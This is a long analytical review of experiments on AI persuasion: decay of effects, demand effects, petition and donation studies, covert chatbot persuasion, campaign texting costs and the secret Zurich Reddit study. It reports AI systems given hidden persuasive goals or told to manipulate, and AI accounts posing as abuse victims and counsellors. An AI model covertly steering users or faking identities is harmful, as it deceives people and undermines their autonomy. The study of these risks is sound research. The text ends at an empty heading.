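The 36% and 42% retained after one month imply half-lives of 0.68 and 0.80 months, or about three weeks. The drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months implies a half-life of 3.6 months. Sampling error in the 1.9-point estimate cannot explain the difference, because the ends of its interval still imply half-lives of 2.0 and 5.1 months.

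With the three-week half-life, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. With the 3.6-month half-life, 83% of the effect should remain after one month, about twice the share Hackenburg and colleagues measured in *Levers*.

Most of the effect may fade quickly while a small part lasts. Two simple curves have this shape. In the first, 15% of the effect is permanent and the other 85% fades with a half-life of about 16 days. The second is a power curve, in which the share of the effect remaining is (1 + days)^−0.274. The table compares both with an exponential curve. In all three, 39% of the effect remains at one month.

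| Curve | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 80% | 39% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Exponential with a permanent 15% | 78% | 39% | 17% | 15% |
| Power | 57% | 39% | 29% | 21% |

For a 12.9-point effect, the last two curves predict 1.9 and 2.7 points after ten months, both within the interval that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The curves differ in whether the remaining effect is permanent or still shrinking, and follow-ups after one week and three months would help distinguish them.

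The mismatch could instead come from differences between the studies. The one-month figures come from experiments in which GPT-4o argued about hundreds of issues using a variety of strategies. In the later experiments, newer models argued about ten issues in longer conversations and were always instructed to provide information. If the effects of those conversations faded more slowly from the start, a single exponential curve could describe their decay.

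The more likely explanation is still that part of the effect fades quickly and the rest lasts, since the opinion articles and the presidential advertisements showed the same pattern. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow up one experiment several times, preferably surveying different participants each time, because answering a survey can itself fix an opinion in memory.

### Sincere and insincere answers

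People who have just talked with a persuasive chatbot may give the answer they think the researchers want. Ten months later, they have less reason to do so and may not remember which side the chatbot took. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last this long.

This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it has little bearing on the 11 points that did not. Those could have been sincere changes that faded, polite answers that people had no reason to repeat, or a mixture, and the follow-up result would be the same in each case. Sincere changes can fade because people forget arguments and hear new ones.

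Even the part of the effect that lasts could come partly from people who remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. In about half of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín collected, researchers held the follow-up in a different setting and told participants it belonged to another study. AI researchers could do much the same by placing their questions in an apparently unrelated survey. If they did this a day after the conversation, when people have had little time to forget, they could also estimate how much of the immediate effect is politeness.

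The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, and both groups had the same opportunity to guess what the study was about.

### Repeated exposure

In practice, persuaders repeat their messages, so effects that fade quickly can still add up. Suppose a day of advertising moves opinion by 0.1 points, the effect has a half-life of four days, and the effects of different days add together. Daily advertising will then raise support by about 0.6 points and hold it there until the campaign stops. Hill and colleagues estimate that about half of the advertising effect that survived to election day in 2000 came from the final week and the other half from the five weeks before it.

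By the same arithmetic, if a monthly AI conversation moved people 9 points and they retained 40% of their total shift each month, that shift would eventually level off at 15 points just after each conversation and 6 points just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is unlikely. People will have heard many of the arguments before, and those who already agree have less room to move. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's influence declined over just ten questions.

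Studies of repeated political messages give these doubts some support. Baum and colleagues cite one in which a second dose of partisan news added less than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. Repetition does make individual statements seem truer. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies, puts the increase at g = 0.37. But believing a statement is different from changing one's mind about a policy, which may depend on many statements and on values.

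Baum and colleagues tried to measure directly how the effects of repeated messages add up, in an experiment from 2017 on legalizing marijuana. They assigned 1,194 people to read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or neither, and another a week later, which made nine combinations with at most 148 people in each. For Fox News, the effect of two articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so the second article might have multiplied the effect or reversed it.

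They calculate that a new experiment with all nine combinations would need 33,083 people, even if the second article worked just as well as the first. An experiment with only three groups (no political article, one article and two articles) would still need 11,028. They conclude that such experiments are beyond most researchers' means.

AI conversations should be much easier to study, because their effects are larger. The Fox News article had an immediate effect of d = 0.14, compared with d = 0.30 for a conversation that moves people 9 points. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the second conversation worked as well as the first, the three-group design would need about 2,400 people. If it worked half as well, the design would need about 9,500, an eighth of the number in *Levers*. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce both figures.

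## Whether changed answers become changed actions

A campaign that moves someone's rating of a policy from 45 to 55 gains little if the person chose the higher number out of politeness, or sincerely changed their mind but never acts on it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the rating. A few have also asked people for a signature or money.

### Answers that please the researcher

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne warned that people in experiments try to be good subjects by working out what the researcher hopes to find and acting in ways that confirm it. Researchers call the resulting distortion a demand effect.

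Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments in online surveys with over 12,000 people, and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. If people like to help, the treatment should have a larger effect on those who know the hypothesis, so

demand effect = (treatment − control, hypothesis revealed) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not revealed)

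On average, this difference was indistinguishable from zero. Some participants were offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. The money made a detectable difference in some experiments, but not when all the experiments were pooled. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same result from Prolific, the website that supplied participants for the AI experiments with debaters.

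*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) objects that demand effects may be missing only because participants barely read the survey. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks give this some support. About a third of people could pick out the hypothesis unaided, and in the first two surveys, telling people the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If 20 people in 100 learn the hypothesis and each shifts their answer by 5 points to please the researcher, the average moves by one point, which is hard to detect. After a ten-minute argument with a chatbot, nearly everyone knows which side it was on, so the surveys are less reassuring about AI experiments than they first appear.

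Researchers can better estimate how large the problem could be by deliberately pushing participants towards an answer. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) did this in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, or about 4 points if the standard deviation is again 30. A distortion of 4 points could account for almost half of the 9.4-point average effect of AI conversations about British policies.

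Small differences are more vulnerable to experimenter demand. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports that deliberately pushing an experiment's two groups in opposite directions never cancelled or reversed a real effect, but did create false effects in large online samples. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

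Asking the same question before and after a conversation could distort answers in either direction. Repeating the question shows people what the study is about, which makes it easier to please the researcher, but it also gives them an earlier answer to stick to. Mummolo and Peterson mention researchers who saved a key question for the final survey because they feared participants would otherwise feel obliged to hold stable opinions.

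A control group removes only part of this distortion, because a chat about holidays contains no argument that people might agree with out of politeness. Suppose a conversation changes people's actual views by 7 points, politeness adds 4, and the wish to seem consistent subtracts 2. The measured effect will be 9 points, however many people take part. Researchers could estimate the first question's effect by asking it of only half the participants, chosen at random.

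### From attitudes to intentions to behaviour

Even a sincere change of attitude may not lead to action. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.30 between people's attitudes to a behaviour and whether they later do it, across 426 studies. The correlation for intentions, meaning decisions to act, is 0.42. Habit explains part of both correlations, since people who already exercise tend to like exercise and keep doing it. Adjusting for past behaviour lowers the correlations to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

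*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that raised intentions in a randomly chosen group and then compared its behaviour with a control group's. Such experiments can show whether changing people's minds changes what they do, which correlations can't. Intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. An effect of 0.36 would raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 66%, or from 10% to about 18%.

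The true loss between intention and action may be smaller than Webb and Sheeran's figures suggest. They included only experiments in which the treatment had significantly raised intentions. That requirement favours studies where chance exaggerated the rise in intentions, but it has less effect on the figure for behaviour.

O'Keefe's research on message variations seems to point the other way. In 2013 he reviewed 29 meta-analyses of 13 variations and found that one kind of message had about the same average advantage over another whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If actions respond only half as much as intentions, one might expect that advantage to be half as large for behaviour as for intentions.

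The findings are compatible because O'Keefe's averages are relative effects and Webb and Sheeran's are absolute ones. Suppose message A raises intentions by d = 0.66 and message B by 0.46. The gap can survive in two ways:

| What happens between intention and action | A's effect on behaviour | B's effect on behaviour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects shrink to 55% of their size | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
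| Both effects lose 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In the second row the gap is unchanged. This could happen if some people promise to act after reading almost any message and then don't. In the first row the gap halves, from about r = 0.10 to 0.05, but this would be hard to detect in a meta-analysis. With 20 typical studies of intentions and 20 of behaviour, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is about ±0.09.

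A campaign can therefore use attitudes or intentions to choose between two kinds of message, but not to forecast how many people will act. Choosing between individual messages this way is less reliable, because average effects on attitudes or intentions can match those on behaviour across studies even when the measures favour different messages in a particular study. AI experimenters now cite research, including O'Keefe's later work from 2021, as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

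### Asking for a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured effects on both answers and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI talked with people for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a petition page, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button.

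The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These absolute effects include the effect of being asked, since nobody asked the control group to sign until the petition appeared. A third group that read a short written appeal would show how much the conversation added.

In the second experiment, the AI changed people's actions more than their opinions. A yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 points, so the 19.7-point effect on action is at least d = 0.39, while support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Webb and Sheeran's data show the opposite pattern. The results probably differ because the AI asked for one specific action that people could take moments later, so they had no time to forget and didn't have to find the petition themselves.

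The second experiment also compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants:

| Strategy | What the AI did | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Used vivid images and described injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
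| Identity labelling | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Asked the person to imagine having done nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about impact | Explained what individual actions achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

Providing facts about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting signatures but among the best for changing attitudes, as in *The levers of political persuasion*. In the first experiment, too, prompts to provide such facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but made almost no difference to signing. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024), a broader review of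 behaviour change, similarly ranks trying to increase people's knowledge as the least effective approach aimed at individuals.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most won the most signatures. They found no sign of this, with correlations of 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But with so few points, these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% intervals run from roughly −0.5 to 0.55 and from −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

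Their data on learning are more convincing. The conditions in which people said they had learned most had the largest effects on attitudes, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations with effects on signatures were −0.15 and −0.16. At least in the first experiment, this difference is too large to be explained by the small number of data points. What people learned seems to have changed their opinions without making them more likely to sign.

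One reason may be that the changes in attitude and the additional signatures came mostly from different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants fewer nuclear weapons doesn't need more facts about them but may need a reason to sign today. An experiment that measured only attitudes would record almost no effect on such a person.

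### Asking for money

In the first petition experiment, people also received a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could donate some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p. People could also earn more money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average. The difference in clicks depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it.

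In those conversations, the AI mostly asked for a signature. Hackenburg and colleagues made donations the goal in the last of their experiments comparing AI with expert humans. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

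| Persuader | Increase in donation compared with control (pence) |
|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6) |
| AI | 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0) |
| AI's lead over canvassers | 14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) |

Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. It persuaded six more people in every hundred to give something, and even if all six had given the whole pound, they would have added only 6p to the average.

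About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice, without a new conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4p (−2.2 to 5.0). The experiment therefore offers no evidence that either created the repeat donors fundraisers depend on.

Small donations from a study bonus may not predict ordinary giving. The participants had only just received the money, and could give it away without finding a bank card. AppcoUK's earlier campaign for the charity raised an average of about £36 per donor, roughly 170 times the AI's 21p. A person might give up most of an unexpected pound after a pleasant chat and still refuse to set up a monthly payment.

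The random bonuses in the petition experiment partly answer this objection. People who received £2 or £4 gave an extra 12p on average, about 4% of their bonus, which is close to the share across all bonus sizes. The effect therefore persisted as the stakes rose from pennies to pounds, though £4 is still much less than a monthly payment. The objection also matters less for the comparison with canvassers, who asked for the same pound. AI is clearly better at winning small, immediate gifts by text, but it would be a mistake to multiply its 21% by a household's income.

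### Petitions, investments and supplements

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers a wider range of actions and had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version it was instructed not to deceive them, and in another it was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The control group read one-sided flip cards, so the results show only AI's effect beyond that of the cards.

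The table gives the share of people who did each thing, calculated from the published counts. The rows on changing sides include only those who initially preferred the other option.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
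| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: changed preference | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policies and investments, AI changed far more minds than the cards did, but its effect on what people did next was much smaller. Only the results for petitions and invested bonuses were statistically significant. For policy donations, neither AI group's result was quite significant on its own, but the two groups together were 2.6 percentage points ahead of the cards (0.2 to 4.9).

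Petition signing rose by 5 to 7 points, much less than the 13 to 20 points in the British experiments, but the studies differed in ways that would produce such a gap. The people who read flip cards saw a case for the petition, while the British control group did not. Gemini also argued for an opinion, whereas the AI in the British experiments asked people directly to sign.

Converting people could also raise the number of signatures without making anyone more willing to sign. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures on the AI's side. If converts signed as readily as everyone else, the extra converts alone would account for about 4 of the 7 points in the manipulative condition.

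The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants this only at the end. The choices were still meaningful because people believed they were giving up real money. Investing a bonus differs slightly from the other actions because people could stake it on whichever mix of funds they had chosen, so it measures confidence in their own plan rather than obedience to the AI.

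Instructing Gemini to be manipulative made no clear difference to any of the six actions, although in the policy conversations it raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%. Appeals to fear and guilt were the tactics most clearly linked to less persuasion, but Gemini may have used them when a conversation was already going badly.

Readiness to act also varied by country. On policies and supplements, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to make a commitment, even though their existing opinions strengthened less. It would therefore be misleading to predict actions in one country from opinions or actions in another. These figures combine the AI and flip-card groups, so they do not show that AI influences behaviour more in India.

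## What happens outside the survey

In nearly all experiments so far, participants agreed to a conversation and were paid for taking part. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* points out that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure in this way. Outside a study, people can ignore a persuader. They may also encounter persuasion without knowing it if whoever controls a chatbot hides arguments in its ordinary help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared hidden persuasion with open persuasion.

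### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A control group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the standard deviation is again 30 points, those effects are about 1 and 11 points. On a yes/no question about the policy, they were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

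Chance can't explain a gap this wide. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and last ratings correlated at 0.8, the margin of error would be about ±1.5 points. The covert effect could then be zero or 2.5 points, but not close to 11.

One likely reason for the gap is that the topic rarely came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If one participant in ten had a full conversation about it, and those conversations worked as well as the open one, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. But the average would be the same if everyone had encountered the arguments and they had a tenth of their usual effect. A chatbot that raised the topic itself could have a much larger average effect in the first case but not in the second.

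The arguments were probably weaker too. A covert argument has to fit inside an answer to some other question, which leaves little room for facts, and a user who wants help with a spreadsheet may skim past it. The effects of arguments from the early weeks also had time to fade. But with a half-life of three weeks, arguments spread evenly over the period would lose a little over half their effect by the end, far too little to explain a tenfold gap.

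Politeness may also have inflated the result of the open conversation. If this demand effect was 4 points, the conversation's real effect was 7 points rather than 11. The covert result is probably the cleaner measure, because people who didn't know that anyone was trying to persuade them had no reason to adjust their answers out of politeness.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a policy few people ask about, but one policy can't represent other topics. People may ask chatbots about their health or an approaching election far more often, and a chatbot could covertly try to persuade them each time it answers.

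Eight weeks is also short compared with how long people may use a chatbot. If the arguments continued at the same rate and each one's effect halved every three weeks, the total effect would level off at about 1.2 points. If 15% of each argument's effect were permanent, as in one of the decay curves that fit the follow-up data, the total would reach nearly 3 points after a year. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

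### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Few persuaders control a chatbot that people already use. A campaign has to get people's attention first, and in the 2026 American midterm elections a growing number tried to do so by text message. According to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a human usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign gives the AI approved material and instructions on how to deal with voters. Even candidates who dislike the technology have used it, including Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, who told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI."

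Most voters targeted by a campaign don't reply. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

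A company that sells AI texting told NPR that its response rate was much higher, at 5–10%. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. These figures could both be true if the company texted each person several times, or if its "responses" included people asking it to stop. The number of conversations is more useful for predicting a campaign's effect.

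### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter first has to receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance. A simple model includes both steps:

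population effect = share reached × share who engage × immediate effect × retention

Suppose a campaign's texts reach everyone on its list, 1.7% reply, and each conversation moves a person by 12.9 points, the average for AI in the experiments with expert human persuaders. The average shift across the list is 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. In those experiments, about 14% of the effect remained five to ten months later, which would leave 0.03 points.

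This calculation assumes that people who reply are as easy to persuade as paid participants, that they stay for a full conversation, and that the topic is an unfamiliar policy. The table shows how the result changes when some of these assumptions change. Its last row assumes that 30% of the public uses a covert chatbot. It uses Kalla's estimate of 1 point for that chatbot's effect, which already accounts for how often the topic came up.

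| Situation | Share reached and engaged | Immediate effect on those people (points) | Immediate effect on the whole group | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | 100% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Campaign texts about a policy | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| The same, but only 15% of those who reply have a full conversation | 0.26% | 12.9 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Campaign texts about a presidential candidate | 1.7% | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
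| Covert chatbot used by 30% of the public | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | unknown |

The third row may be the most realistic for policies, because Tadepalli and NPR both report that only 10–20% of people who respond stay for a long exchange. The covert chatbot has by far the smallest effect per person but moves the whole group slightly more than the texts do in their best case.

The model also leaves out the 98.3% of people who read at least part of the text and don't answer. A shift of just 0.05 points among them would add about a quarter to the total effect of the conversations if the text persuaded them, or subtract about a quarter if it annoyed them. Irritation at political texts could easily matter as much as the conversations. One Ohio voter told NPR that she gets up to five a day and that they make her "super, super annoyed."

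*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalises the point. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An average message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more total impact than a very persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

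The campaign texts fit this argument. Replacing the AI with a champion debater, whose conversations moved people by 8.3 points, would lower the effect on the whole list from 0.22 to 0.14 points. Raising the reply rate from Wisconsin's 0.9% to 1.7% raises that effect from 0.12 to 0.22 points, a slightly bigger change.

But AI can increase exposure as well as persuasiveness. The 10,000 replies in Wisconsin are about as many conversations as a professional canvasser in the donation and policy experiments had typically held in their whole career. A campaign could never have hired enough debaters to answer everyone in the days before an election. AI's more important advantage here may be that it can talk to thousands of people at once, even if it persuades each of them no better than a person would.

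### The cost of persuading one person

Chen and colleagues combined exposure and persuasiveness to estimate the cost of persuasion. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting lower college tuition for illegal immigrants, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher's video and the chatbot each raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the increase was about 5 points a month later. The chatbot's effect was the same whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer Claude model with ordinary campaign advertisements on three issues and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

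To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. In a second campaign, they offered people $1 to take part. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific, which supplied their survey participants.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded person |
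|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the language model cost about five cents per conversation. Almost all the rest was spent getting somebody to talk to it, so a cheaper model would save very little, while a more persuasive one would save more. In the later experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conversations on the same immigration policy had an immediate effect of about 20 percentage points. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost would fall to between $31 and $47.

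The chatbot's apparent advantage over advertising depends on an assumption about how much of the video's survey effect would remain on YouTube, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, but assumed the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect, even though the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than survey participants.

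If an advertisement keeps 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbot methods. It would be cheaper than all of them if it kept more than about 2%. The researchers' choice makes sense for a study of AI risk because it avoids understating what AI could do. But it makes the published ranking an upper bound on AI's advantage, and advertising could well cost less per persuaded person.

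Chatbots would also be difficult to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If these worked as well as the ones in the survey, they would persuade 57,000 people, or 0.04% of those who saw the advertisement. Even this estimate may be too high for a campaign, because the advertisement carried a university's name and people may trust a university more. These people would also have changed their view of only one policy, which is a much smaller change than switching their vote.

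### A secret experiment on Reddit

In the advertising trial, most people had no interest in talking to a persuader. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, they give it a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts without telling anyone what they were. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, describes how they produced each reply. Language models wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before posting. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI:

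| Version | Share of replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: saw only the post | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| Personalized: also had the author's estimated age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| Community-aligned: trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Ordinary users' replies, for comparison | 3% | 2 to 3% |

The three AI versions are comparable because the researchers assigned them at random. Personalization made a difference of about one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly eight, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about whether it helps. The community-aligned replies did worse, but they came from a single specially trained model while the others came from a mixture of three, so either the training or the choice of model could explain the difference.

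The comparison with humans is much weaker, because no human group took part in the experiment. The 3% comes from whatever ordinary users wrote, including careless remarks, and most of those users didn't write 16 drafts. The AI also answered only posts that required no knowledge of recent events, whereas people answered whichever posts they liked. A fair test would have assigned some of the same posts to skilled people who were trying equally hard.

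The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic version did better than about 98% of them, and the personalized version did better than about 99%. The AI therefore didn't just beat people who rarely take part, but these users chose which posts to reply to and may have spent only a minute on each reply.

The analysis excluded more than half the posts because somebody later deleted them, leaving 478. If people who delete their posts are harder to persuade, the AI's rates are too high. But even if no deleted post would have produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would still be about 7%, twice the ordinary users' rate, assuming the three groups were about the same size. So deletion can't explain the whole gap, though a poor choice of comparison could explain much of it.

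The secrecy made the experiment more realistic but much harder to defend, since nobody had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to inform the community only afterwards. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For the personalized replies, the researchers had a model guess people's characteristics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

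Checking each reply for harmful content was an inadequate safeguard, because an inoffensive reply can still contain false claims about its author. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, since a reader who awards a delta to a supposed trauma counsellor may be responding to the credentials more than the argument.

Linch calls the study unethical but argues that its unfairness makes it more relevant to the worst uses of AI, since malicious persuaders will lie too. That is reasonable, but the setting was also unusually favourable because everyone whose post the AI answered had publicly invited people to change their mind. The result is better evidence of how well AI can persuade a willing audience than of how easily it can find one.

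### The case for small effects and the case for large ones

Several writers in the autumn of 2026 concluded that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the world. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion is now easy to produce but attention is scarce, and that people with firm views are harder to move. The reply rates and the advertising trial support both writers' arguments.

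Linch places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional persuader, despite its victories over experts. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and spreading ideologies, so AI can beat a champion debater in a ten-minute text conversation and still rank below professionals by this definition.

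Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on them described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. This is good evidence that AI-written text doesn't attract an audience by itself. It is weaker evidence about the best operations, because OpenAI could report only the ones it had caught, and the report dates from 2024.

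The argument for larger effects starts with how many people already talk to chatbots. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the main chatbots in March 2025, and use has grown since. If a hidden instruction affected 121 million people as much as Kalla measured, about 1.2 million of them would change their answer to a yes/no question. Reaching that many users would require several companies to cooperate, or one very popular chatbot, and the instruction would have to go unnoticed.

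Some voters also start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one Los Angeles voter asked Claude how to stop a candidate she disliked from becoming mayor, and Claude recommended the incumbent. In a poll presented after California's June primary, 15% of voters planned to learn about candidates from a chatbot, and 62% planned to use Google search, which now puts AI summaries above its results. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) calls that 15% "a decisive slice in close races". Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for the American left, so it has a financial interest in campaigns believing this.

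Under the exposure model, if all of the 15% used chatbots that favoured the same candidate and moved them by the 2 to 3 points found for American presidential candidates, average support would shift by roughly 0.3 to 0.45 points. That could change the winner of a very close race. But people who intend to use a chatbot may not do so, and ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to promote a candidate. If different models leaned in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out. On the other hand, people who ask for advice may be more undecided than those in the experiments, and so easier to persuade.

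Supporters of this view also stress that AI makes repetition cheap. At five cents a conversation, a campaign could afford to contact people many times. Ten rounds of texts, each answered by 1.7% of a list, would get 17% to take part only if different people replied each time. In practice, the same people would probably reply again, while others blocked the number. Repetition is a greater advantage for a chatbot that people return to willingly, although later conversations would probably work less well than the first.

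Few people reply to campaign texts, so it is hard to believe claims that campaign bots outperform the best human persuaders. The sceptics therefore have the better case about campaign texts. Their case is much weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult, but the only lengthy experiment on these is Kalla's, which tested a single policy.

### Election results and polling errors

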